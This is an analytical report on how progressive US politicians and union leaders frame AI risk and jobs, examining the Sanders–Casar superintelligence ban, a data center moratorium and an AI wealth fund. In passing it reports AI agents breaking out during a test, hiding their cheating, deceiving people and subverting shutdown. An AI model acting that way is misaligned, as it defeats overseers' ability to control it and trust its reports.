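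When Casar and Sanders introduced the bill on September 23, Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is consistent with his fear of superintelligence, because a program that only designs drugs doesn't need to outdo people at everything else. But the pause could still conflict with his hope for medical breakthroughs, since researchers increasingly use the general-purpose models whose development he wants to pause.

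Casar kept making the labor argument after he took up the other one. Three days after announcing the ban, he gave an interview to the news outlet MeidasTouch, and Common Dreams' *'We Don't Have to Let It Happen'* (2026) quotes him almost entirely on work. He said that Silicon Valley's answer to mass unemployment was a small universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone). He thought it fine for people to have extra money or work fewer hours, but "completely dystopic" to accept 10 or 20 percent unemployment so that a few men could be very rich. He recalled the robber barons of the late nineteenth century, who tried to capture the government until the public fought back.

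The lack of any public check on the companies therefore links his two concerns. Like Sanders, he blames a few rich men, but he relies more on the ordinary idea that the government regulates dangerous businesses. A ban on machines that outdo people at nearly everything would also stop the machines most able to take their jobs, so one law could address both concerns.

How firmly Casar believes in the risk is harder to judge than with Sanders, because his warnings about control came after the summer's news and nothing he said earlier compares with Sanders's April panel. But he kept giving those warnings after the news had passed. At a September 15 conference in Washington he called for an end to the AI arms race, as Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026) reported. When Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law to slow AI development, Casar thought it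 too weak and said, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," a line that Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) put under its headline on December 1.

He told Politico that consultants were advising candidates to avoid the subject of AI altogether because the industry might spend millions against them.

### Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez

Ocasio-Cortez's position is the hardest to determine. She and Sanders introduced a bill whose stated purpose was the safety of humanity, but her own statement in the March release from Sanders's office named immigration agents using AI to watch Americans, sexually explicit fake images of women and children, and rising electricity bills. She then asked for a framework to deal with "the existential harm AI poses to our society". None of the harms she listed could end humanity, so she probably meant that AI threatens a decent society.

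At the press conference, Ocasio-Cortez said the country should learn from its failure to regulate the internet. Fox News' *Sen Bernie Sanders and Rep Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez push proposal* (2026) quotes her as wanting "prosperity for the many over exorbitant profits for the very few". Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill to Pause AI Data Center Construction* reports that when asked whether slowing down would help China, she answered that once companies supplied their own energy, invested in infrastructure and stopped "free riding" off Americans, "then we can continue to develop and explore this technology". She did not think the bill denied science or American competitiveness.

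That answer is better evidence of her view than her use of the word "existential". A company could meet every condition in it by paying for its own power plant, and then build a machine that nobody could control. Anyone whose main fear was loss of control would have had to mention safety, or whether China would stop too. The bill did set safety conditions, but on this occasion she defended it as a measure about who pays.

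Commentators disagree about whether Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez shares Bernie Sanders's view of AI. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, a British opinion article from the spring, says that both treat AI that matches human intelligence as a near-term possibility. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, published in the left-wing American magazine The Nation, Paris Marx (2026), a critic of the technology industry who rejects existential risk, instead praises her for not believing the stories that Sanders repeats. Marx notes that in November 2025 she warned about "AI psychosis" (delusions that conversations with chatbots can feed) and about the damage that a collapse in AI investment could do. Common Dreams reports that she told a House subcommittee that month that the government should not rescue AI companies "should this bubble pop".

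Ocasio-Cortez's statements in September support Marx's reading. Donald Trump had dismissed calls for more regulation by writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "high-IQ president". She called this "reckless", according to Raw America's *AOC and GOP Senator Unite in Opposition to Trump’s AI Agenda*. Executives had just been warning that AI might become uncontrollable, but she pointed to corruption, since the AI industry was Trump's biggest donor. She was "very worried for the working class" because pensions and retirement accounts hold AI stocks that could crash.

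A few days later, *Langer ut mot KI-gambling* (Grasaas-Stavenes, 2026), an article in the Norwegian left-wing newspaper Klassekampen, reported that she considers the fear of evil AI robots a distraction from the industry's dangerous speculation and corruption. The article paraphrases her in Norwegian, so "evil robots" may be cruder than what she said. If the paraphrase is fair, she not only leaves extinction out but also thinks that talking about it helps the people she opposes.

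Her position has a gap too. Extinction does become less likely if investors overvalue AI because it can do much less than its makers promise, but investors can also lose fortunes on a technology that works. Internet stocks crashed in 2000, and the internet still went on to change how most people live and work. An AI crash might slow dangerous research by cutting off its funding, or leave it to the few companies rich enough to survive.

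The disagreement matters beyond Congress because, as Klassekampen also notes, many consider her a favorite for the next Democratic presidential nomination. Two days after that article appeared, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reported that progressives in Congress wanted potential presidential candidates to make the ban a priority. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," Sanders said.

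### Ro Khanna

Ro Khanna attacks the wealth of Silicon Valley's executives without opposing their industry. When he appeared with Sanders in February, he warned of a "new gilded age" run by billionaires who, he said, tell him they would have been heroic conquerors in another era. In May he was promoting a jobs plan called "Work for America". Lorena Gonzalez, who heads California's federation of labor unions, praised it for putting workers first, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*.

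Khanna spoke about danger mainly in connection with China. He is the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and while Xi Jinping was visiting Washington in September, Khanna issued a statement asking for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". He said Americans were deeply concerned about AI's "potential risks", but did not name them.

His request for inspections suggests that he had a large-scale danger in mind. Congress can tax AI companies or protect workers without China's permission, but it needs China's cooperation to guard against an accident or a weapon that would harm both countries. The request fits worries about AI-designed viruses, cyberattacks or loss of control equally well, so it belongs with general warnings of catastrophe. He also signed Casar's letter to OpenAI and Casar's call for hearings.

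The three politicians' answers on China show how they differ. Casar wants a treaty to keep anyone from building superintelligence, while Khanna wants inspectors and common standards for systems that the United States and China will keep building. In March, Ocasio-Cortez treated China as a matter of competitiveness.

### Other warnings of catastrophe

In November, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) quoted a congresswoman, apparently Arizona Democrat Yassamin Ansari, who asked how many more engineers and scientists had to warn of the "catastrophic consequences of inaction" before Congress would regulate the industry. She relied on their warnings and did not describe the danger herself.

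Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, used similar language in July, when he and a Republican, Nathaniel Moran, proposed requiring developers of the most powerful AI to be able to shut it down. His office's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), justifies this by the "catastrophic harm" that some systems could cause. It came two days after OpenAI disclosed its breach, but work on the bill had probably begun earlier. A kill switch directly addresses loss of control, but the bill does nothing for workers who lose their jobs to AI that behaves as intended. Lieu belongs to his party's House leadership, and "progressive" describes him less well than it does Casar.

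Ed Markey, a progressive Massachusetts senator, wrote the Green New Deal resolution with Ocasio-Cortez. In 2023 he and Lieu were among the sponsors of a bill to keep AI from launching nuclear weapons without human control. Like Casar's objection to the drones, the bill concerns people handing a decision to a machine, but here the decision could kill millions. Markey has also proposed a separate bill against discrimination by automated systems.

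Chris Murphy, a Connecticut senator, used much more alarming language than Markey. After Anthropic reported in November 2025 that Chinese hackers had used its AI to attack companies and governments, he wrote on X that AI would destroy us sooner than people thought unless regulation became an urgent national priority. Yann LeCun, who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny, replied that people seeking regulatory capture were playing Murphy. Murphy did not say in the post whether "destroy" meant killing everyone, wrecking the economy or ruining democracy. He did not come from the left of his party, but he has moved closer to it by becoming an economic populist.

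Alex Bores fits the label least clearly. He is a New York state legislator who sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and ran for Congress in 2026, and Straight Arrow News describes him as an "AI-safety advocate". He came to the issue through safety, whereas Casar came to it through labor. His campaign shows that candidates who take up the issue can face well-funded opposition. Politico reported that Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry, spent about $8 million trying to defeat him in the primary. The fund had reason to oppose his regulations regardless of his views on extinction, but its spending makes it harder to argue that politicians who warn about AI are helping AI companies.

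### Those who talk only about the economy

Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts treats AI as a financial danger. "I know a bubble when I see one," she said in April, in remarks published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). She compared the behavior of a few billionaires and technology executives to the recklessness that led to the 2008 financial crisis, and called for reforms to protect families, workers and small businesses before a crash.

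Warren said that AI had enormous potential and that she could not predict its future, but could see its effect on the economy. This leaves open the possibility of existential risk without asserting it. If Klassekampen's account is right, Ocasio-Cortez arrives at similar policies from a less neutral view of AI.

| Politician | Danger from AI itself | Labor and inequality | How the two connect |
|---|---|---|---|
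| Greg Casar | Systems too powerful to control or turn off | Mass unemployment, a few trillionaires, prices set with personal data | The same companies escape public control |
| Ro Khanna | Unspecified risks that call for inspections | A new gilded age and a jobs plan | Mostly separate proposals |
| Ted Lieu | Catastrophic harm that a shutdown could stop | Not part of his kill switch bill | No connection in the bill |
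| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez | Surveillance, fake images and delusions | Power bills, corruption and pensions at risk | Fear of rogue AI distracts from the rest |
| Elizabeth Warren | She leaves the technology's future open | A bubble that could hurt workers and small businesses | Does not arise |

### Outside the United States

In April 2023, a few weeks after the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act published a reply. They included Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat who was co-leading the Parliament's work on the law. The twelve thought parts of the letter were alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed urgent political attention, and they asked for an international summit. They came from several parties, so the reply isn't evidence of a shared position on the European left.

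British politicians have gone further. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians, many of them Labour, had backed a statement from the campaign group ControlAI asking for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. The statement cites the experts who call reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, and warns that superintelligence would endanger national and global security. Like Casar, it makes an exception for specialized AI in science and medicine. But it praises such systems for boosting growth and does not discuss who will own them or who will lose work. Politicians of the left and the right could therefore both sign it, so a Labour member's signature is little evidence of whether that member connects extinction with inequality.

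The LabourList article makes the connection but comes to a different conclusion. LabourList is a news site for Labour supporters, and the article's author does not speak for the party. The article rejects the belief, which it says has been common on the left, that AI is "simply fancy autocomplete" or a marketing ploy. It takes the more extreme risks seriously and mentions that AI scheming, in which a system hides its aims from its testers, is making safety tests harder. But it argues that Britain cannot copy Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez, because the British economy depends heavily on American technology investment and the country could lose its influence in Washington and San Francisco if it limited AI development.

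Britain may have more influence than the article suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, though Google could move the work elsewhere. The proposals also do not go far enough to address the danger the article describes. A government could redistribute AI's profits, reduce its climate footprint and protect workers from sudden job losses, as the article proposes, while a company built a system nobody could shut down.

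## What the progressive bills on AI would do

Sanders introduced three bills on AI in 2026, and only the last would forbid companies to build a system that nobody could shut down. The AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which he announced with Ocasio-Cortez in March, would stop construction of the data centers where companies train and run AI. The American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, from June, would give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Casar introduced in September, would outlaw the most powerful systems and pause work on others.

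None of the three bills has become law, and none had much chance of a vote in a Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors could therefore write what they wanted without bargaining, which makes the texts useful evidence of their priorities. The lack of bargaining may also explain some loose wording, which will matter more in January, when Sanders plans to reintroduce the September bill in a Democratic Congress.

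### The data center moratorium

American bills often open with "findings", in which Congress sets out its reasons for acting. Those in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) consist almost entirely of other people's words. They begin with ten warnings, six of them about jobs. Jim Farley of Ford expects half of American white-collar jobs to disappear within a decade, and Bezos reportedly plans to replace at least 600,000 warehouse workers with robots. Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" is ninth, between Ellison's forecast of constant surveillance and a warning about Zuckerberg's enormous data center in Louisiana.

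The warnings are followed by calls for regulation or a slowdown from Musk, Hassabis, Amodei, Altman and the signers of the 2023 and 2025 open letters. The passage from the 2023 letter raises the questions of whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and whether they should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Quoting it let the sponsors put the two fears side by side without arguing that they are related. Congress would likewise find only that Hinton gave his estimate, without endorsing it.

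The bill would halt the building and upgrading of AI data centers. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", whatever its size, and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly what 16,000 American homes use on average, if it also has liquid cooling or the dense power supply that AI chips need. A company could not avoid the halt by spreading its computers over several 19-megawatt sites, because each would still be running AI at scale. A large liquid-cooled computer would count as an AI data center even if it only forecast the weather. The bill does not define "at scale", so a judge would probably have to.

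Existing data centers could keep running, and companies could keep training models in them. The bill would cap data center capacity, though Sanders's office called it a pause in the development of AI. This would slow the companies down, because each generation of frontier models has tended to need more computing power than the last. It would not have prevented the breakout that OpenAI disclosed in July, which happened on computers the company already had.

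Congress could lift the halt by passing one or more laws that ensure all of the following:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, so that they are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent AI from displacing them and through a public share in the companies' wealth.
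- New data centers do not raise anyone's power bill, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They create union jobs at prevailing wages, and nearby communities can reject them.

The new laws must also expressly end the moratorium. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium, as it can any statute, so the conditions work as an opening position in a negotiation. The sponsors rank neither concern above the other, since the moratorium would stay in place if electricity bills kept rising, even with a perfect system for testing AI, or if nobody tested the AI, even with generous protection for workers.

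For someone worried mainly about extinction, the safety condition has an important weakness. It applies to products before their release, but a company can lose control of a model it has not released. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke out during a test. Under the March conditions, a company might run a dangerous system for months before federal reviewers first saw it.

Sanders gave the labor conditions a much broader meaning than the bill's text does. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, he wrote that the safeguards would mean a much shorter workweek with no loss of pay, guaranteed decent housing, health care and education for all Americans, and protection for children's emotional well-being and learning. The bill does not mention the workweek, housing or children. On his reading, the halt would last until the United States had rebuilt its welfare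 state, and few people who want data centers would accept that condition. On a narrow reading, Congress might satisfy the displacement clause with a retraining program, because it only has to put "policies in place".

From the right, *'Safe and Effective'*, on the commentary site Dossier, objects that the bill names no agency to approve AI products, does not define "safe and effective", and puts no limits on what might threaten "the future of humanity", so each administration could decide for itself. It predicts that officials would use this power to censor chatbots whose answers they dislike. The complaint about the wording is accurate, but the bill would require Congress to write a separate law setting up a licensing office, and the definitions would belong there. The power could still be abused under any administration, so progressives who trust a Democratic one to judge threats to humanity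 have to consider how a hostile one would use it.

The Energy Department would have to publish a report on each AI data center every three months. The required topics include water use, greenhouse gases, cooling chemicals, noise, wages and the number of jobs created, but not what the AI can do. The department could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits. The bill sets no prison term for a company that builds anyway.

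### The chip export rule

The moratorium would bar American companies from exporting chips, or computers containing them, for use in AI data centers or for training or running AI at scale in any country without laws "comparable" to those that would lift the moratorium at home. The rule would also cover chips already abroad if someone there tried to resell them to another country or another buyer for those purposes.

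A country would need laws comparable to all of the bill's conditions, including those on power bills, union jobs and local consent. Probably no country has all of these laws now. Read literally, the rule would cut off Britain, Japan and Germany along with China on the day the bill became law. Sen. Bernie Sanders told the Senate in February that nobody should want to win the AI race, and in March his office presented the rule as a way to stop it.

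This was the sponsors' answer to the objection that a halt in the United States would only give other countries the lead, and it is a better answer than opponents usually admit. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, so the rule would slow almost everyone for a while. But it would also give every government a strong reason to develop its own chips, as China is already doing. Countries that comply would gain only the right to keep buying, and the bill does not require negotiations with any of them.

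The U.S. Senate recorded the bill as S. 4214 on March 25 and sent it to its commerce committee.

### The ban on superintelligence

The September bill shifts the target from data centers to AI itself. It would permanently ban superintelligence and cover a system's whole life, from the planning stage onward. The bill is almost entirely about danger, and the one-page summary its sponsors published on September 3 doesn't mention wages, unions or electricity.

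The pause covers "advanced AI", which the bill defines, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations. That is ten trillion trillion individual calculations, such as multiplications. The European Union's AI Act uses the same number to identify the general-purpose models it presumes are riskiest. The measure is crude, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of arithmetic. Its great advantage over testing the finished model is that a company can calculate it before training starts.

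The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter, a federal license to operate. The company would submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call. The department, advised by a board of scientific and technical experts, would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

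The pause is shorter on paper than the March moratorium because its end depends on the department, and Congress would not have to pass anything more. But the president would control the timing. A president who disliked the pause could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who wanted it to continue could leave a few posts empty. Donald Trump would presumably try to end it quickly, given that he told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

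The sponsors say the penalties resemble those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. People who violate the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains this as forced dissolution, in which a company loses its legal charter and can never do business again. A fine would do little to deter a company that expects to earn trillions from a superintelligence, but the threat of dissolution might.

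The government would also have to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, with the new department working alongside the State Department. The September 3 summary adds cooperation with allies and export controls, but as matters of policy, whereas the March bill had an automatic cutoff. The ban would apply in the United States even if no other country agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that people inside and outside the industry had objected to this. He replied with the argument against voluntary promises, which left open what the United States should do if China refused.

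### Why "match" matters

Sanders and Casar changed the definition of superintelligence between the announcement and the bill. Their September 3 summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI with abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans over a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The bill they introduced on September 23 covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. An Associated Press report in Fortune, *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), likewise describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability".

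The difference decides whether the definition includes AI that is only as good as people. Suppose a company builds a system that does legal research, accounting, programming and medical diagnosis about as well as a competent professional, but no better. This would be artificial general intelligence, or close to it. It would be a superintelligence under the September 3 wording, and its makers could go to prison, but it would not be one under the September 23 wording. The newer text also requires "most" domains, where the older one required only a "broad range", which a system could cover while still being very bad at many other things.

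Human-level AI matters more to workers than superhuman AI, because an employer can replace an accountant with anything as good as the accountant and cheaper. A ban on AI that matches people would be the strongest job protection anyone in Congress has proposed, although the sponsors did not present it that way. Dropping the word "match" removes much of that protection.

The sponsors may never have meant to ban human-level AI. Their press release, issued the same day as the summary, described systems that "surpass human intelligence", which is the later meaning. In interviews, Casar has used another test, whether people can control the system or turn it off. The tests are not equivalent, because a machine could outdo people at everything and still obey them, and a much less intelligent one could spread across the internet and be very hard to remove. The bill would permanently ban the obedient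 machine, even if scientists later agreed that it was safe. The 2025 statement that Hinton and Bengio signed, which the March bill quotes with approval, would have lifted its prohibition at that point.

The second part of the definition in both versions covers AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The summary gave overthrowing or undermining the American government as an example, and the September 23 text added the destruction of humanity. This part is much closer to what people mean by existential risk. It is also far harder to test, because it would be unsafe to let a system try to overthrow a government to see whether it could.

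The definition also doesn't say whether to compare the AI with the average person or with the best specialists. Current models already beat the average person at many mental tasks, since the average person cannot write software or read a chest X-ray, but they look much less impressive beside the best specialist in each field. A regulator who chose the average person would count many current models as superintelligent, while one who chose the best specialists might not count any for years.

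### Precursor characteristics

The wording of the definition matters less because the bill contains a much wider prohibition. The libertarian magazine Reason, which went through the introduced text in November, reports that the bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such traits.

The first banned capability is being able to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others, according to Reason and Roll Call, are getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving people, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of these capabilities. The ban on deployment covers a company's internal use, whereas the March bill regulated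 only released products.

The first trait brings human-level AI back under the ban. AI research is mental work that people do, so a system that matched people at most mental work could very probably do AI research too, which would make it a precursor, if not a superintelligence. A system good at everything except AI research would be a narrow exception, but companies want that ability more than almost any other, and nobody knows how to remove it while leaving the rest of a model's programming and scientific skill intact.

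The bill singles out AI research because of recursive self-improvement (RSI), a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI again, possibly too fast for people to follow. Of the six traits, this one is most clearly connected with loss of control. Yet *Reason* points out that the bill mentions "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI" and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he would like a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. Such a bill would drop the new department and probably most of the other traits, but it would still have the hard task of defining what counts as automating research.

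Press accounts differ on how strict the list is. The Next Web, following the sponsors' section-by-section summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for, while Reason quotes the text itself and reads it as an outright ban. The September 3 summary had proposed something in between, with the new agency overseeing the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. If Reason reads the text correctly, the sponsors loosened the definition of superintelligence in September and greatly tightened the rules on everything just below it.

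### One model, clause by clause

OpenAI released a model called Astra on September 3, the same day Sanders and Casar announced their ban. OpenAI's president said Astra could qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Walker. The table shows how the main clauses would apply to Astra.

| Clause | Does it cover Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training took 10^25 operations or more | Almost certainly | Outside estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, at about twice that |
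| Matches or exceeds people over a broad range of tasks (September 3 wording) | Probably | The president's own remark |
| Beats people in most domains or tasks (September 23 wording) | Unclear | Depends on the tasks and on the people |
| Could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Probably not | No public evidence of such an ability |
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Yes, on the sponsors' view of current models | They described today's models this way |
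| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | Yes, on the same view | They described today's models this way too |
| Can deceive people | Probably | OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July |
| Can help design weapons of mass destruction | Depends on tests | The bill would need a measure of how much help is too much |

The president's remark shows how the September 3 wording could have changed the way the industry talks. Executives like to announce that they have reached human-level AI because it impresses investors. Under that definition, the announcement would have come close to admitting wrongdoing.

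The two rows on AI research and hacking matter most, because the sponsors have said that today's models can do both. When they introduced the bill, they argued that it was urgent because current models could hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI", which are both traits the bill lists. By their account, then, the leading companies would be breaking the law on the day the bill took effect. The magazine Reason mainly objects that the bill would punish people for what a system might one day lead to, not for any harm it had done.

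The clause applies to a system that automates research *or* greatly accelerates it, and the sponsors have already said that today's models automate it. It could therefore cover Astra even if someone disputed whether Astra "greatly" accelerates research. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. Lawyers might disagree about whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

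The pause is supposed to be temporary, with charters to follow, but the permanent ban covers any model with a precursor trait. If most models above 10^25 operations have at least one of the traits, there may be hardly any frontier AI left for the department to charter. It would mostly supervise companies as they tried to train the traits out of their models or destroyed the models.

The sponsors could accept this. Casar had said in September that the companies already had models "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled", so it would be strange for the law to leave those models alone. If that's their view, Reason is objecting to the purpose of the bill. But that view fits badly with Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI, and with the word "precursor", which suggests something that comes before the danger. It would be more honest to tell voters that the bill could take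 away the chatbots many of them use at work.

A narrower definition would avoid that. The bill could, for instance, cover a system only if a regulator found that it performed AI research without human direction above some measured rate, or let a company keep a model with hacking skills if working safeguards blocked access to them. These changes would rely on tests that barely exist and on companies' safeguards, which failed repeatedly during the summer.

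### Prison for recklessness

Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In criminal law, acting recklessly means knowingly taking a serious risk without intending the harm that may result.

This standard would affect AI companies more than most companies. Developers train an AI system rather than programming its abilities line by line, then find out what it can do, and larger models have often surprised them. An engineer who starts a big training run therefore knows that the result might be able to deceive people or speed up AI research, even if the engineer intends neither. Under a recklessness standard, that knowledge could be enough to convict, so a careful lawyer would advise against starting the run.

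But a law against only intentional violations would achieve almost nothing, because no company intends to build a machine that escapes its control. If the danger is real, it will come from people who knew about it and hoped for the best, and a recklessness standard covers them. The objection is stronger against the list of traits than against the recklessness standard. Twenty years in prison seems proportionate for recklessly building something that could overthrow a government but not for recklessly building a chatbot that can lie, and the text as Reason describes it puts both under the same prohibition.

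The word "possess" raises a similar problem. Many companies, especially Chinese ones, publish models that anyone can download and run. If one of these has a listed trait, a student with a copy on a home computer possesses a forbidden system. Prosecutors would probably ignore the student, but the bill would be relying on their discretion instead of defining the offense precisely.

### Lost benefits

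The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, responded to the announcement within hours. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity, and lower costs for American families at a time when politicians say affordability is their priority.

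Castro was responding to the September 3 summary, which had a broader definition, and Castro's argument was strongest against that version. Casar's hope that medical breakthroughs would continue under the ban is partly justified, because most specialized programs, such as those that predict protein shapes, need far fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

The list of precursor traits undermines that hope because it also applies to narrow systems. Software that designs medicines can often design poisons. In 2022, researchers at a small drug company set their drug-finding program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Whether that program would count as giving "uplift" to the design of chemical weapons depends on a definition the new department would have to write. The sponsors cited AI-designed viruses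 as a reason to act. Medicine is probably the field where it is hardest to separate the AI Casar wants from the AI he fears.

Castro lists what the country would lose by stopping and concedes only that advanced AI "presents real questions", without weighing one against the other. If a cancer drug were delayed by five years, many people would die, and a sponsor of the bill should be willing to admit it. But the drug could still come after a delay, whereas extinction would be permanent. The argument therefore depends mostly on the size of the risk, which the bill's supporters and opponents estimate very differently. Castro's point about family budgets also assumes that AI's savings would reach families. Sanders disputes this, and his March bill would have made companies prove it first.

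### Owning the companies

The June bill deals with that dispute directly. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, describes a plan to give the public half-ownership of the country's largest AI companies. A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund owned by a state, and most began with oil money. Sanders's would begin with a one-time 50 percent tax on the companies, paid in stock. Public representatives would hold voting shares and as many board seats as the private owners, and could use them to "block decisions that hurt our citizens", in Sanders's words.

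A $7 trillion fund holding half the companies' stock implies that the companies together are worth about $14 trillion. The dividend of about $1,000 a year for each American would cost about $340 billion a year, roughly 5 percent of the fund. The fund could sustain that only if its shares kept gaining value at about the same rate. If the shares fell by half, the same dividend would take almost a tenth of the fund each year, and the fund would shrink quickly.

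A ban on superintelligence could easily cause such a fall, and the public would bear half of the loss. The ban would outlaw the product many investors are betting on, and the pause would also stop the companies from improving what they sell now.

Public ownership can give a government a financial reason to protect the companies it regulates. American states have faced a similar conflict with tobacco. Since 1998 cigarette makers have paid them billions of dollars a year under a legal settlement. In 2003, when a court ruling in Illinois threatened to bankrupt Philip Morris, many state attorneys general asked the court to ease the terms because their budgets relied on the money. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would face a worse conflict. If it found that a company had built a superintelligence, the penalty would be to dissolve the company, which would wipe out the public's half along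 with the investors'.

The far left voiced a similar suspicion before Sanders introduced the bill. The World Socialist Web Site's *Bernie Sanders' AI "sovereign wealth fund"* (2026), published by a Trotskyist movement, calls the plan a state bailout of AI companies that would give Washington a stake in "propping up their speculative valuations" and bind the companies to the military. Its evidence includes the plan's friendly reception. Altman asked to see Sanders, spent nearly an hour in his office, and told him he also wanted the public to hold stock in AI companies, though less than 50 percent. Two days later, Trump confirmed that his administration had been negotiating its own stake in OpenAI for more than a year.

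"Bailout" is the wrong word for a plan that takes half of a company's stock without paying for it. The article also goes too far in claiming that the fund would not improve the conditions of a single worker, though $1,000 is less than a typical full-time worker earns in a week and would do little for someone who had lost their job. The article is more convincing on incentives, because a government that owned half of OpenAI would have a reason to want its shares to rise. Altman's readiness to support a smaller stake suggests that he does not expect a public shareholder to be especially hostile.

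Sanders wants the shares for the votes as much as for the money. With equal numbers on a board, the public's representatives could block a dangerous project before any regulator heard of it, which is an advantage over outside inspection. But they could not push through decisions of their own, and they would answer to whichever government was in office. In 2026, the president thought the country had to win the race to superintelligence.

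Other countries already use a partial solution to this conflict. Norway invests its oil revenue in thousands of companies abroad so that its savings don't depend on the price of oil. An American fund could likewise sell its AI shares gradually and buy a broad mix of other investments, so that after some years a ban would cost the public very little. But selling the shares would also mean giving up the votes that Sanders wanted them for.

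## What union leaders and union documents say

Most American union leaders who discuss AI focus on jobs. The clearest exception is Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity and has asked for a pause for that reason. No other head of a large American union appears to have done this.

### Randi Weingarten

Weingarten's union, the AFT, has 1.875 million members, including nurses and public employees as well as teachers (AFT, 2026). In *AI safety must be the priority* (AFT, September 20, 2026), she urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. According to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*, she said warnings that "rogue AI agents could dominate and even extinguish humanity" were "no longer the stuff of science fiction".

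She wrote this after the summer's breakouts and Jacob Coxon's resignation, when many people were saying similar things, but her union had cited the risk of extinction more than three years earlier. Its executive council met on June 1, 2023, days after Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed the one-sentence statement on that risk. The council's resolution, AFT's *Social Media, Artificial Intelligence and Generative Artificial Intelligence*, quotes the statement.

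AFT's *AI resolution aims to help build ‘guardrails’* describes the council's other worries, including misinformation, racial bias, pressure on public colleges to move teaching online, and public employees losing work to chatbots. Weingarten's example was a student handing in a ChatGPT essay on the War of 1812. The council asked for ethical development and strict rules on privacy, security and well-being, none of which would do much to prevent extinction. The council seems to have used the experts' statement mainly to show that the subject was serious. According to AFT, Weingarten said after a Senate forum on AI later that year that the technology raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind".

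As late as the spring of 2026, Weingarten wrote in *The Race Around AI* that AI was "here to stay" and that she was not calling for a ban. She wanted people rather than chatbots in charge of society, which for her included a living wage, affordable health care and the freedom to form a union. She mentioned a threat to humanity's future in half a sentence, and her examples of machines taking over were mostly from schools, such as the humanoid robot that Melania Trump had suggested might one day teach.

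In *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (December 1), Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until enforceable safeguards were in place and independently verified. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

Safety testing might not keep up with such a loop. Suppose an AI took a year to build its first successor and each later round took half as long as the one before. All the later rounds together would fit into a second year. A three-month safety test would take as long as the third round of development and longer than any round after it. A company racing its competitors would be tempted to skip the test. Nobody knows whether the rounds would shorten like this, because experiments still need computers and time, but the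 example shows what Weingarten means by improvement that "could accelerate beyond meaningful human oversight and control".

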